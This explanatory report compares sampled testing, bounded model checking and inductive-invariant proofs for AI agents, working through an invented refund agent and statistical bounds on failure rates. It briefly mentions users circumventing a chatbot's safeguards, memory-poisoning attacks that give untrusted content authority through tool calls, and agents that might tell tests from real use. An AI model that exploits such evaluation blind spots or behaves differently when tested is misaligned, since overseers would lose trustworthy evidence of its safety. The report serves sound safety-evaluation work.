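# What sampled testing of AI agents can establish compared with exhaustive verification

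## Executions, safety properties and the levels of evidence

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that what it writes can move money, change files or send messages. People can judge whether an agent is safe enough to use in two broad ways. In testing, they run the agent many times and look at what happened, which shows them some of the things it might do. They may deliberately search for situations that make it misbehave (red-teaming) or try to bring out the most it can do (a capability evaluation). In formal verification, they write down a mathematical model of the system and a precise rule that it must never break, and a computer then establishes that no course of events in the model breaks the rule. This result covers everything the model allows from stated starting conditions, but nothing that the model leaves out.

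Several kinds of evidence cover more than one observed run but less than all possible runs. The levels of evidence are easy to confuse because "verified" in a product document can mean a thousand passed tests, an exhaustive check of the first ten steps, or a proof about runs of any length.

### Agents and executions

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison settled on this definition of an agent built on a large language model (LLM): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives nearly the same definition and distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. In an agent, the language model picks the next step. It reads the conversation so far and requests a tool call, the surrounding software runs the call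 and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends or some limit stops it.

An execution, or run, is an agent's course of actions and observations from start to stop. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, write it as a sequence ⟨s₀, a₀, …, sₙ⟩, where each s is a state and each a is an action. The initial state s₀ is everything fixed before the execution begins: the agent's instructions, its permissions, the condition of the databases it can access, and whatever it has saved in memory from earlier work. Two executions from the same initial state can still differ, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and tools return different results on different days.

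The full state of a real agent would include every word of the conversation and the contents of every computer it can reach. Nobody records all of that, so someone who models an agent picks a few variables that matter for the question at hand. A state of the model is one assignment of values to those variables, and the state space is the set of all states the modelled system can reach.

This example uses an invented agent that handles refunds for a shop. Anthropic names refunds as a typical action for customer-support agents. Three yes/no variables describe the agent: whether it is logged in to the customer's account, whether a manager's approval is in force, and whether that approval dates from the current session. The agent has four actions.

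- Log in opens a session.
- Obtain approval works only inside a session. It puts an approval in force and marks it as belonging to the current session.
- Refund works only inside a session and only with an approval in force. It changes none of the three variables.
- Log out closes the session, so that no approval belongs to the current session any more. It ought to cancel the approval too. Because of a programming fault, the approval stays in force.

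An action attempted at the wrong moment has no effect but still counts as an action. The agent starts logged out, with no approval.

Real agent software has faults of this kind. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reproduced one with a live language model in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. A tool needed human approval to run, and once approved, it ran with the value 10. When the software resumed a second time with an edited decision, LangGraph reused the first decision and the tool ran again with the old value. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar hazard for an agent that pays invoices, where an approval can become outdated before the payment runs.

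### Safety properties

Alpern and Schneider's *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986) informally defines a safety property as one stipulating that some "bad thing" does not happen during execution. For the refund agent, the bad thing is issuing a refund that nobody approved in that session. An execution that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation, so a recording of a finite run is enough to show it.

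A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, such as every entitled customer getting a refund. A finite run cannot refute a liveness property, because the refund might still come later. Safety properties alone are easy to satisfy because, as RWTH Aachen's *Safety and Liveness Properties* points out, doing nothing fulfils them. For example, a refund agent that never refunds anyone satisfies its safety properties.

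Much of the AI literature uses "safety" more loosely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form. This report uses the narrow meaning because it is the useful one for comparing tests with proofs. A specification is a precise written statement of the properties a system is checked against. For agents, it is often a formula of temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually". The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan's safety property as such a formula over the sequence of the plan's actions and states.

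The refund agent needs its third variable because "logged in, approval in force" doesn't show whether a refund would be legitimate, which depends on the order of earlier events. The simplest kind of check looks only at single states. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, part of a tutorial on a specification language, explains that only "bad states", particular configurations of the variables, can violate an invariant. The modeller therefore adds a variable that records just enough history. A forbidden refund is then visible in a single step, in which the agent issues a refund while the third variable reads "no".

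### Existence, rate and universal claims

"This agent can issue an unapproved refund" is an existence claim, so a single execution in which the agent does so proves it conclusively. Tuan and Sanyal describe a money-laundering screening agent at a Vietnamese bank that handled 27 new customers correctly in a trial but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. The two misses prove that the agent could let a sanctioned name through, while the 27 correct cases prove only that it could also get things right.

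A rate claim is about how often executions break a property. For example, "Fewer than one execution in ten thousand contains an unapproved refund" is a claim about the violation rate, the probability that an execution drawn from a stated distribution breaks the property. A random sample from that distribution can support the claim, within a margin of error that depends on the sample's size. A single violation shows only that the rate is above zero.

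A universal claim is about every execution in a stated set, for example "no execution of up to twenty actions contains an unapproved refund". One counterexample refutes it. A sample can prove it only if the sample happens to include every execution in the set. An exhaustive check can prove it, but the value of the proof depends entirely on which executions were in the set.

The gap between a low failure rate and a claim that a system never fails matters more when an adversary chooses the situations. In *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge*, Hui, Lu and colleagues (2026) study the rules by which several computers agree on a value while some of them crash. They assume an adversary who picks the worst pattern of crashes, and write that "A protocol that works 99.9% of the time is useless". Similarly, a shop might tolerate one wrong refund in a thousand if the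 errors were random, but not if a fraudster learned how to trigger the error and did so every day. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated over several months, but whose safety precautions users got around within a day of its release.

### From one execution to all of them

Suppose someone runs the refund agent once and sees it log in, get approval, issue the refund and log out. Nothing went wrong, but the evidence covers only that execution.

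Now suppose a team runs the agent a thousand times, each time with five actions drawn uniformly at random. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, all equally likely, and exactly one breaks the rule: log in, obtain approval, log out, log in, refund. A violation requires an approval in one session and a refund in a later one, which takes all five actions in that order. The probability that all thousand runs miss this sequence is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 38%. The team would then have a clean result, meaning a set of tests with no observed violation, for an agent that can issue a refund without valid approval.

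The figure of 1 in 1,024 holds only for uniformly random actions, and language models do not choose actions that way. An agent that has learned from tidy examples may almost never log out in the middle of a task, which would put the violation rate far below 1 in 1,024. Customers with bad connections, who force the agent to log in repeatedly, could push the rate far above it. The rate depends as much on the distribution of situations the agent meets as on the agent itself. *Agentproof* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing the structure of agent workflows before they run, points out the same weakness in tools that check a running agent: they cannot detect a missing human approval step unless a test happens to trigger the faulty path.

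A bounded check covers all executions of up to k steps from a given initial state, so finding a violation within those steps does not depend on chance. Tuan and Sanyal define the check as passing if and only if every execution trace of length at most k satisfies the property. For the refund agent with k = 4, there are 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 sequences, and the check passes because none contains an unapproved refund. With k = 5, it always finds the violation. The pass at k = 4 was correct, but it did not show that the agent was safe beyond four steps. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, includes a machine-checked proof that its bounded search collects a state exactly when the supplied model can reach it from the initial state within k steps. If none of the collected states is bad, the model cannot reach a bad state within k steps, but it might reach one at step k + 1.

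If the software limits an agent to k actions, a bounded check to k covers every execution from a given initial state. Anthropic describes it as common for developers to stop an agent after a maximum number of turns. The check does not cover changes that one execution leaves behind for the next.

Listing every sequence of actions can't cover executions of every length, because there is no maximum length. The number of sequences also grows quickly, from 1,048,576 for ten actions to more than a trillion for twenty. However, the agent's possible next steps depend only on its current state, so two histories that end in the same state have the same possible futures, and that state needs to be checked only once. Breadth-first search uses this fact. It starts from the initial state, tries every action, and records each state it has not met before. It then does the same from each of those states,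 and stops when no action leads to a new one. On the faulty refund agent, the search goes as follows.

| Actions so far | Newest action | Logged in | Approval in force | Approval from this session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no | no | no |
| 1 | log in | yes | no | no |
| 2 | obtain approval | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | log out | no | yes | no |
| 4 | log in | yes | yes | no |

A refund from the last of these states breaks the rule, and no action from any of the five leads to a sixth. Three yes/no variables allow at most 2³ = 8 states. Trying four actions in each of five states takes 20 small checks, which together cover every execution of the model from an empty start, of any length. Because the search moves outward one action at a time, the first violation found takes the fewest possible actions to reach.

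The main tool for such searches is TLC, the model checker for TLA+, a language for describing a system by its initial states and permitted steps. *AgentRFC* (2026) takes the shortest counterexample that TLC produces for a communication protocol between agents and replays it against a live implementation. This is useful because a successful replay shows that the real system, not just the model, has at least one execution that violates the property.

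State spaces rarely have as few as five states. *Pramana* (2026), a scheme by which agents check each other's claims, passed a complete search of 38,563 states across three deliberately small models, each with its audit trail capped at six entries. The search of a larger model, with three claims, two agents, two verifiers and one human principal, ran out of computing resources after visiting 166 million states without finding a violation. Finding no violation among the states visited is a weaker result than finding none in the whole model, so readers need to check which one a paper reports. They also need to check any caps, which can hide violations. *TraceFix* (2026), which checks how agents coordinate, limits the length of its message queues, but its checker reports any execution that would exceed the limit as a violation, so the cap cannot hide anything.

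### Proof by an inductive invariant

Suppose a programmer fixes the fault so that logging out cancels the approval. Breadth-first search on the repaired model finds only three states (empty, logged in, and logged in with a current approval) and no way to break the rule. A short argument can also show that the rule holds without a search, and arguments of this form still work when there are too many states to visit, or infinitely many.

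Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, sets out the method. Let I be the condition that should hold in every reachable state. To prove it, find a formula Inv that meets three requirements:

1. Init ⇒ Inv: Inv is true in all initial states.
2. Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′: if Inv is true in a state, it is true after any permitted step from that state.
3. Inv ⇒ I: wherever Inv is true, I is true.

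A formula that meets requirements 1 and 2 is an inductive invariant. It holds at the start and every step preserves it, so it always holds.

For the refund agent, I is "the agent is never logged in with an approval in force from an earlier session", since a bad refund can go out only from that state. I itself cannot serve as Inv because it fails requirement 2. When the agent is logged out and an old approval is still in force, I is true, but logging in makes it false. The repaired agent can never reach that logged-out state from an empty start, but requirement 2 covers every state in which the formula is true, reachable or not. The stronger formula "any approval in force belongs to the current session" does work. It is true at the empty start, where no approval is in force, and every action keeps it true. Logging in changes neither of the approval variables, obtaining approval sets both to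 "yes", a refund changes nothing, and logging out cancels the approval. Whenever the stronger formula is true, I is also true, so every execution from an empty start is safe, whatever its length.

The same argument fails for the unrepaired software only at the line about logging out, which is where the fault is.

Finding the stronger formula is usually the hard part. In an example from *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents try to write such proofs, the agent uses counterexamples from TLC to refine its guesses at an invariant. Only a separate proof checker can accept the result. Human experts also use model checking before proof. *TLA Proofs* (2016) uses the model checker to look for errors in an algorithm before anyone attempts a proof.

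### Starting states and numbers of agents

The safety proof for the repaired agent holds only "from an empty start". Suppose the shop gives the agent a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, and on the day of the repair this memory still holds an approval from last week. The agent then begins logged out, with an approval in force that belongs to no current session. If it logs in and issues a refund, it breaks the rule in two actions, even though the software has a valid safety proof.

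The proof is valid, but the invariant was false at the start, so Lamport's first requirement was not met. Proving that every step preserves a condition guarantees nothing if the condition did not hold to begin with. Plain testing can easily find this failure. Of the 1,024 sequences of five actions from the old-approval start, 220 break the rule, about 21%. A dozen random runs would very probably expose it, provided that somebody thought to begin them from that memory. From an empty start, the same repaired software would not break the rule even in a billion runs, so the choice of initial state matters far more here than the size of the sample.

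Saved memory is the part of an agent's initial state that people most easily forget. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, describes the typical attack, in which an untrusted source writes something into memory, a trusted process later reads it, and a tool call then gives it authority it never had. Without saved memory, a successful attack ends when the task ends. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls saved memory "a privileged state variable" for this reason and recommends that agents keep as little of it as possible, in a form that people can review and revoke.

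A universal claim can cover more starting states if the software allows it. Suppose that logging in also cancels any approval still in force when it opens a new session. Then the agent is safe whenever it starts logged out, whatever its memory holds, and the simple condition I, which earlier failed as an invariant, meets all three requirements. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, has a main theorem of this kind. It holds "for every execution from a well-formed initial state, under any attack" and guarantees that each value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user typed or explicitly endorsed. Someone still has to make sure that the deployed agent's memory is well-formed when it starts.

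A check can also silently fix the number of agents. Suppose two copies of the refund agent share a single approval record. The first agent logs in, the second logs in and obtains approval, and the first then issues a refund in a session where nobody approved anything. Neither repair prevents this execution, and even an exhaustive check of a single agent would not include it. Model checkers need concrete numbers, and *TLA Proofs* notes that a model usually assigns particular values to constants such as the number of processes. Hui and colleagues checked their protocols exhaustively for up to four processes with three failures. They say that showing correctness for an arbitrary number requires an inductive proof, which they leave for later work.

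*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) treats agents as arbitrary computer programs and proves that if a mechanical procedure never certifies an agent that is unsafe on a fixed input, it must fail to certify some agent that is safe on that input. The theorem does not apply to a model with eight states, for which a complete search always gives an answer. For programs in general, however, it means that the lack of a proof is not evidence that an agent is unsafe.

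### Two published ladders

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scale of eleven levels for verifiers, their word for whatever produces the assurance that a system meets its specification. Level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 3 are tests, first ad hoc, then standardised, then with randomly filled templates. Levels 4 and 5 are fuzzing, in which a program generates inputs and adapts them to the system's responses. At Level 5, the program also has access to the system's internal states. At Levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran for ever, and Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes proofs that the probability is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider guarantees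 strong from Level 8 upwards.

The refund agent shows why eventual coverage is not enough. If random five-action runs continue forever, they hit the faulty sequence with probability one, but after a thousand runs there is still a 38% chance that none of them has hit it.

Tuan and Sanyal's scale has five levels: V1 simulation, V2 probabilistic bounded checking, V3 a runtime monitor, V4 bounded model checking and V5 theorem proving. It is aimed at businesses that must satisfy a regulator before they deploy an agent. The table below sets both scales beside the levels of evidence that the refund agent passed through. The alignment is approximate because neither scale was designed around the set of executions that a claim covers.

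| The claim covers | Result for the refund agent | Dalrymple and colleagues | Tuan and Sanyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One execution | A normal refund; nothing follows about others | Level 1 | V1 |
| A distribution, through a random sample | 1,000 runs miss the fault with probability 38% | Levels 1 to 3 | V1, or V2 with a stated bound |
| All executions up to k steps from one initial state | Passes at four steps, fails at five | No level of its own | V4 |
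| All executions of any length from given initial states | Fault found within five states; repaired version proved safe from an empty start | Levels 9 and 10 | V5 |
| All executions from every permitted initial state, or for any number of agents | First repair fails on an old saved approval; both repairs fail with two agents | Levels 9 and 10, if the model includes them | V5, on the same condition |

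The two scales make different distinctions. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish many ways of searching but put every sound bound, from a small failure probability to outright proof, on Level 9. Tuan and Sanyal separate bounded from unbounded proof, the distinction behind the four-step check's failure. Their V3, runtime monitoring, fits poorly among levels of pre-deployment rigour, because a monitor controls the agent by stepping in when it breaks a rule and provides no evidence beforehand about what the agent will do. Neither scale distinguishes proofs by initial state, so Tuan and Sanyal's V5 includes both a proof that starts from an empty memory and one that covers every possible memory.

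The paper's pilot, with 1,800 generated test scenarios, belongs at V1. An agent receives the verdict "Approved" on its certificate at a pass rate of 95%. The faulty refund agent, which fails on one random sequence in 1,024, would score about 99.9% and be approved. Such a pass rate supports a claim about the tested distribution, but people who read "Approved" may well think it covers more than that.

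Evidence also varies in who produced it. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades agents on that basis, from a developer's own tests, through tests that anyone can re-run, to tests by a third party independent of both developer and assessor. It requires at least five repetitions of every scenario. Independence guards against carelessness and dishonesty, but it does not enlarge the set of executions covered. An outside laboratory that runs five-action samples has the same 38% problem as the developer.

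### Why the order is not simply weak to strong

The rows of the table concern different objects, so they don't rank evidence from poor to good. A test run uses the actual agent, with its language model, tools, network delays and any faults nobody has thought of, while a proof covers a formal model of the agent.

Suppose the shop's approval service caches each approval for ten minutes, so a cancelled approval can keep working for up to that long. The three-variable model doesn't include the cache, so the inductive proof is still valid for the model, but the real shop issues unapproved refunds. A tester who happened to log in twice within ten minutes would see one of these refunds.

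Dalrymple and colleagues make this dependence part of their definition, in which a guarantee holds relative to a specification and a world model, the mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. They grade world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7, on separate scales. A readable Level 10 proof can therefore rely on a world model that is an unexamined neural network, and such a proof would deserve little trust. Their framework also gives a bound on the effect of errors in the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps relative to that model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The true probability may be much higher, but a flawless proof alone does not raise the bound.

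They answer the objection by saying that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts those assumptions where people can inspect them. That seems right but incomplete. Testing also rests on a large unwritten assumption, that the situations in the tests resemble the situations in use, and that assumption fails badly if an agent can tell the two apart. The two kinds of evidence go wrong in different ways. Sampled tests can miss a rare execution of the real system, while a proof can cover every execution of a modeled system that differs from the one deployed.

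The refund model does not include the language model. Tuan and Sanyal object that model checking assumes well-defined transition functions, which agents built on language models lack. The refund check avoids this problem by letting the agent take any of the four actions at any moment. Its result then holds for every language model in the loop, including a clumsy or malicious one, because the guarantee comes from what the log-out and refund tools permit. However, this approach can only verify properties that the tools can enforce. It cannot check whether the agent lies to the manager to get the approval, because that depends on what the language model writes, which the three variables do not represent.

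## What a count of test runs establishes

A thousand random runs of the faulty refund agent have a 38% chance of showing no violations. Such a result still excludes some violation rates, because an agent that broke the rule in one run out of ten would almost certainly break it at least once in a thousand runs.

### The upper bound from a clean result

Suppose that each run breaks the rule with probability p, whatever happened in the other runs. All n runs then pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the luckier a clean result has to be. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate for which a clean result would occur only one time in twenty, which they find by solving

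(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 this gives 0.30%, or about one in 334. The refund agent's true rate under random actions, one in 1,024, lies below that bound. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medical researchers in 1983.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the case of 520 runs, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If none of the 520 runs produces a harmful output, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%, or one in 174. This bound comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that also handles results with violations. A single violation in 520 runs raises this bound to 0.91%. A two-sided 95% interval for zero violations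 reaches 0.71%, so a laboratory that publishes a bound should say which kind it is.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true failure rate is above 0.57%, fewer than one in twenty test campaigns of this size will find no failures. The probability that the rate is below 0.57% also depends on what was plausible before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

A bound is easier to judge as a number of incidents. At 100,000 runs a day, a rate of 0.57% means about 574 violations a day, so the clean result is compatible with any daily number from zero to about 574. To lower the bound to one expected violation a day, the team would need about 300,000 clean runs, as many as the agent does in three days. Even then, the bound would apply only to situations like those in the tests.

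### How far a clean result should shift belief

Someone who has to approve an agent may care less about a bound than about how much more confident the tests should make them. Kaur gives a way to calculate this in a single-author preprint. Kaur claims no new mathematics, but works out what the 1983 result means for the design of AI evaluations.

The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the bad one, a run causes harm with probability p_u. Under the good one, the probability is p_s, which Kaur sets at half of p_u because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. A clean result has probability (1 − p_u)ⁿ under the bad hypothesis and (1 − p_s)ⁿ under the good one. Dividing them gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

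Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

The odds of the bad hypothesis after the tests are the odds before the tests multiplied by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 means the tests were uninformative.

Clean runs provide weaker evidence against rarer harms, because the absence of a rare harm is less surprising. With 520 clean runs and a p_u of one in 100, Λ is 0.07, so the odds of the bad hypothesis fall by a factor of almost 14. With a p_u of one in 1,000, Λ is 0.77, and someone who initially gave the bad hypothesis a 50% probability should lower it only to about 44%. At one in 100,000, Λ is 0.997, so the odds barely change.

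Turning the formula round gives the number of clean runs needed for a chosen shift. These are Kaur's figures:

| What the clean result should achieve | p_u = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the bad hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time if the rate is p_u | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
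| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 5% row applies the rule of three in reverse, with no second hypothesis. Which of the other rows applies depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds of the bad hypothesis are O₀, then Kaur shows that release is justified once Λ is at most 1/(L·O₀). A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a delay and starts from even odds therefore needs the hundredfold row. Even at one in 100, AdvBench's 520 prompts are too few for that row, though they are enough for the other three.

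Each step to the right in the table multiplies the work by ten, so any limit on the number of runs sets a lowest rate that a clean result can say much about. For a limit of N runs and a required ratio τ, that rate is approximately

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)],

where r is p_s divided by p_u. Kaur takes N as 100,000, and r and τ as one half, which gives 1.4 in 100,000. Below this rate, even 100,000 clean runs would not halve the odds of the bad hypothesis. For harms suspected to be that rare, the preprint recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. It does not claim to know which harms those are. The limit also assumes independent trials with a fixed rate, and a skilled attacker who adapts to the model may get more information from each attempt.

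This result is for comparing a rate with half that rate, but an easier comparison would change it little. Comparing p_u with a tenth of itself lowers p_min from 1.4 to 0.8 in 100,000, and comparing it with zero only halves the original figure. Distinguishing a rate from nine-tenths of that rate is much harder and takes five times as many runs. The warning about small benchmarks therefore holds, but a laboratory that hopes to show a modest improvement needs many more runs than the table suggests.

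The ceiling of 100,000 runs is weaker because it is an assumption about budgets, and p_min is inversely proportional to the number of runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes a framework for re-testing agents after changes, puts a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so 100,000 runs would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million. But Bhardwaj's own experiments comprised 7,605 trials for $227, about three cents each. At that price, $300,000 would buy ten million trials and lower p_min to 1.4 in ten million. So "no feasible benchmark" depends partly on current prices, although a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many runs at any price.

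### When one observed harm outweighs a clean result

The likelihood ratio for one harmful output in n runs is (1/r)·[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹. At 520 runs and a p_u of one in 1,000, it is 1.54, which shifts the odds more than the clean result's 0.77 and in the opposite direction. Kaur calculates the p_u at which the two results carry equal weight as ln(1/r)/[2n(1 − r)]. For 520 runs, that is 0.13%, or one in 750, and the single harmful output carries more weight only below that rate.

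At a harm rate of one in 100, a clean result and a single observed harm both favour the good hypothesis. An agent with a harm rate of 1% should produce about five harms in 520 runs, and one with half that rate between two and three, so a single harm fits the better agent. The preprint presents the fact that a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single harm at this rate as a strong defence of clean results, but this doesn't show that a clean result outweighs evidence against the agent. At rates between one in 750 and one in 375, a clean result does outweigh a harm that counts against the agent. Above one in 375, a single harm no longer counts against it.

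The crossing point also depends on the good hypothesis. If the good hypothesis is a rate one-tenth of the bad rate, the crossing point rises from one in 750 to about one in 400. If it is the universal claim that harm never happens, there is no crossing point, because a single harm refutes it regardless of the number of clean runs.

### Runs that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that runs are independent, but runs in a test set seldom are. Developers often build a benchmark from a fairly small number of templates, each reworded many times, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. Dividing the total number of runs, n, by the design effect gives the effective sample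 size.

With ten runs in a group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the runs carry only a little more than half the information of the same number of independent runs. With 25 in a group, the design effect is 3.4. A set of 520 runs then carries about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound from a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the formula is only a first approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own violation rate. With the same groups and correlation, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. Both methods show that the simple bound is too optimistic, but their results differ enough that a laboratory should say which it used. If runs within a group always give the same result, the 520 runs are equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and the bound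 is 13%.

Agent test runs are naturally grouped by initial state. A team that runs 26 tasks 20 times each has 520 runs, but only 26 chances to find a fault that depends on something in the saved memory. Repeating the same tasks more times would narrow the bound for those tasks but provide no information about others.

### Long executions

Agents take many steps in one execution, so a small violation rate per step can produce a much larger rate per execution. If each step has probability q of a violation, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one violation in 50 steps is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. This is 4.9% for a per-step rate of one in 1,000 and 39.5% for one in 100. A clean result on 520 single-step tests allows a per-step rate of up to 0.57%, at which a quarter of 50-step executions would contain a violation.

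Suppose the shop wants fewer than one violation per thousand executions of 50 steps. The per-step rate would have to be below one in 50,000, and supporting that claim takes about 150,000 single-step tests without a violation. The shop could instead test 2,995 complete executions without a violation. That is also about 150,000 steps, but it doesn't require assuming that steps fail independently.

That assumption is badly wrong for the refund agent, whose violation takes five actions in order. Tests of single actions from an empty start would never find the violation, however many were run.

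### Estimates with a fixed margin

Many test campaigns find some violations, and the team then wants to know the rate to within a stated margin. One established method is statistical model checking, which generates random executions, checks each against a formal property, and estimates the probability that an execution satisfies the property. Despite its name, it samples executions rather than checking all of them, so its estimate applies only to the distribution they were drawn from.

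The usual sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) applies the inequality to answers from language models. For results that are either 0 or 1, the chance that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Requiring this chance to be no more than δ gives

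n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n must be at least 18,445. A margin of a tenth of a point needs a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million. The formula is conservative because it has to hold for any rate, including rates near one half, where results vary most. If all 18,445 runs had no failures, the rule of three would give a much tighter upper bound of 0.016%.

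Software can use fewer runs by estimating variability from the runs themselves. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulated population in which a language model controlled one of the agents. It needed only 20 simulations for a 95% interval no wider than 0.1, whereas Hoeffding's formula would have required 738 for the same width. Needing fewer runs mattered because the 20 simulations took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds for a version without the language model. This method works for quantities such as the share of satisfied agents in a population. It fails for rare violations, because a sample with no violations has no variability, and an interval calculated from its variance would have zero width.

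### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A developer usually has to turn an estimate into a decision. Bhardwaj proposes that agent tests return one of three verdicts. The tester chooses a required pass rate and calculates a confidence interval for the true pass rate. If the whole interval is at or above the required rate, the agent passes. If the whole interval is below it, the agent fails. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", and the tester needs more runs.

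In Bhardwaj's example, the agent must succeed in 85% of its runs, and it succeeds in 90%. After 50 runs the confidence interval starts at about 79%, and after 100 at about 83%, so the verdict is inconclusive both times. After 200 runs it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes. An ordinary test report, which compares only the 90% with the 85% target, would have recorded a pass after 50 runs.

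The framework can also use sequential testing, which checks the result after every run and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. By the paper's formulas, telling a 90% pass rate from an 80% one takes 190 runs with a fixed sample size, or an average of about 54 with sequential testing. The paper's worked example gives lower numbers (109 for the fixed test, and 34 for a sequential test of an agent that has got worse), which do not follow from those formulas. Sequential testing does reduce the number of runs, but anyone planning a budget should recalculate the figures.

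Reporting a result as inconclusive is better than forcing a verdict. The value of a pass still depends on the requirement, and a required pass rate of 85% allows 15% of executions to fail. If the requirement were 99.9%, a pass using the same interval would take 3,838 runs without a failure. At $5 to $15 a run, that verdict would cost about $19,000 to $58,000.

Comparing two versions of a system takes more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one, so a benchmark large enough to show that a harm rate is below 1% can be far too small to show that a new model is safer than the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each version, according to Kaur. AdvBench's 520 prompts give a 23% chance.

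### Splitting a rare event into stages

An event with a probability near one in 100,000 may take about a million direct samples to estimate reliably, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), and nearly all of those samples will not contain the event. Some methods estimate such rates with much less work but require an extra assumption.

One of them splits the rare event into stages that are each fairly common, estimates the probability of each stage given the one before, and multiplies. The refund agent is an ideal case. Under random actions, the violation needs five particular actions in order, each with probability one quarter. A tester can run 1,000 trials of a single action from the empty start and count how many log in, then run 1,000 more from the logged-in state, and continue this way through all five stages. The product of the five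 fractions estimates the true rate, 1 in 1,024, with a typical error of about 12%. This takes 5,000 actions in total. A thousand complete runs would take the same number and may well contain no violation.

The tester needed to know the stages. Someone unaware that an approval could survive a log-out would have had no reason to restart trials from the state "logged out, approval in force". In general, the method requires a score for how close an unfinished execution is to a violation. The ideal score is the probability that the violation will eventually happen, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that at the start of an execution this probability is the rate the tester wants to estimate. Training a model to predict the score runs into the same difficulty, because an event with probability μ occurs only about once in every 1/μ ordinary runs.

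Good scores exist for some behaviours. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models write far too much or fall into repetition, using stages with a probability of about 0.1 each. Severity can serve as the score because both behaviours come in degrees, but it can't for an unapproved refund, which either happens or does not.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested a splitting method on problems with known answers. They estimated how often a random input would make a very small language model, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and Wu and Hilton had already measured them with 2³² random inputs for each type of text. The method searches through the model's internal activations, the numbers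 from which the model calculates its next token, rather than through texts. It relies on a fitted description of how those activations normally vary, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to places where the fit was wrong.

Competing methods that searched through input texts often found no example of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Another method consistently estimated too high, which made it the better choice when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. This matters for safety decisions, because an underestimate can lead to an unsafe release. These results do not yet show that splitting works for a long execution by an agent with tools.

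### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

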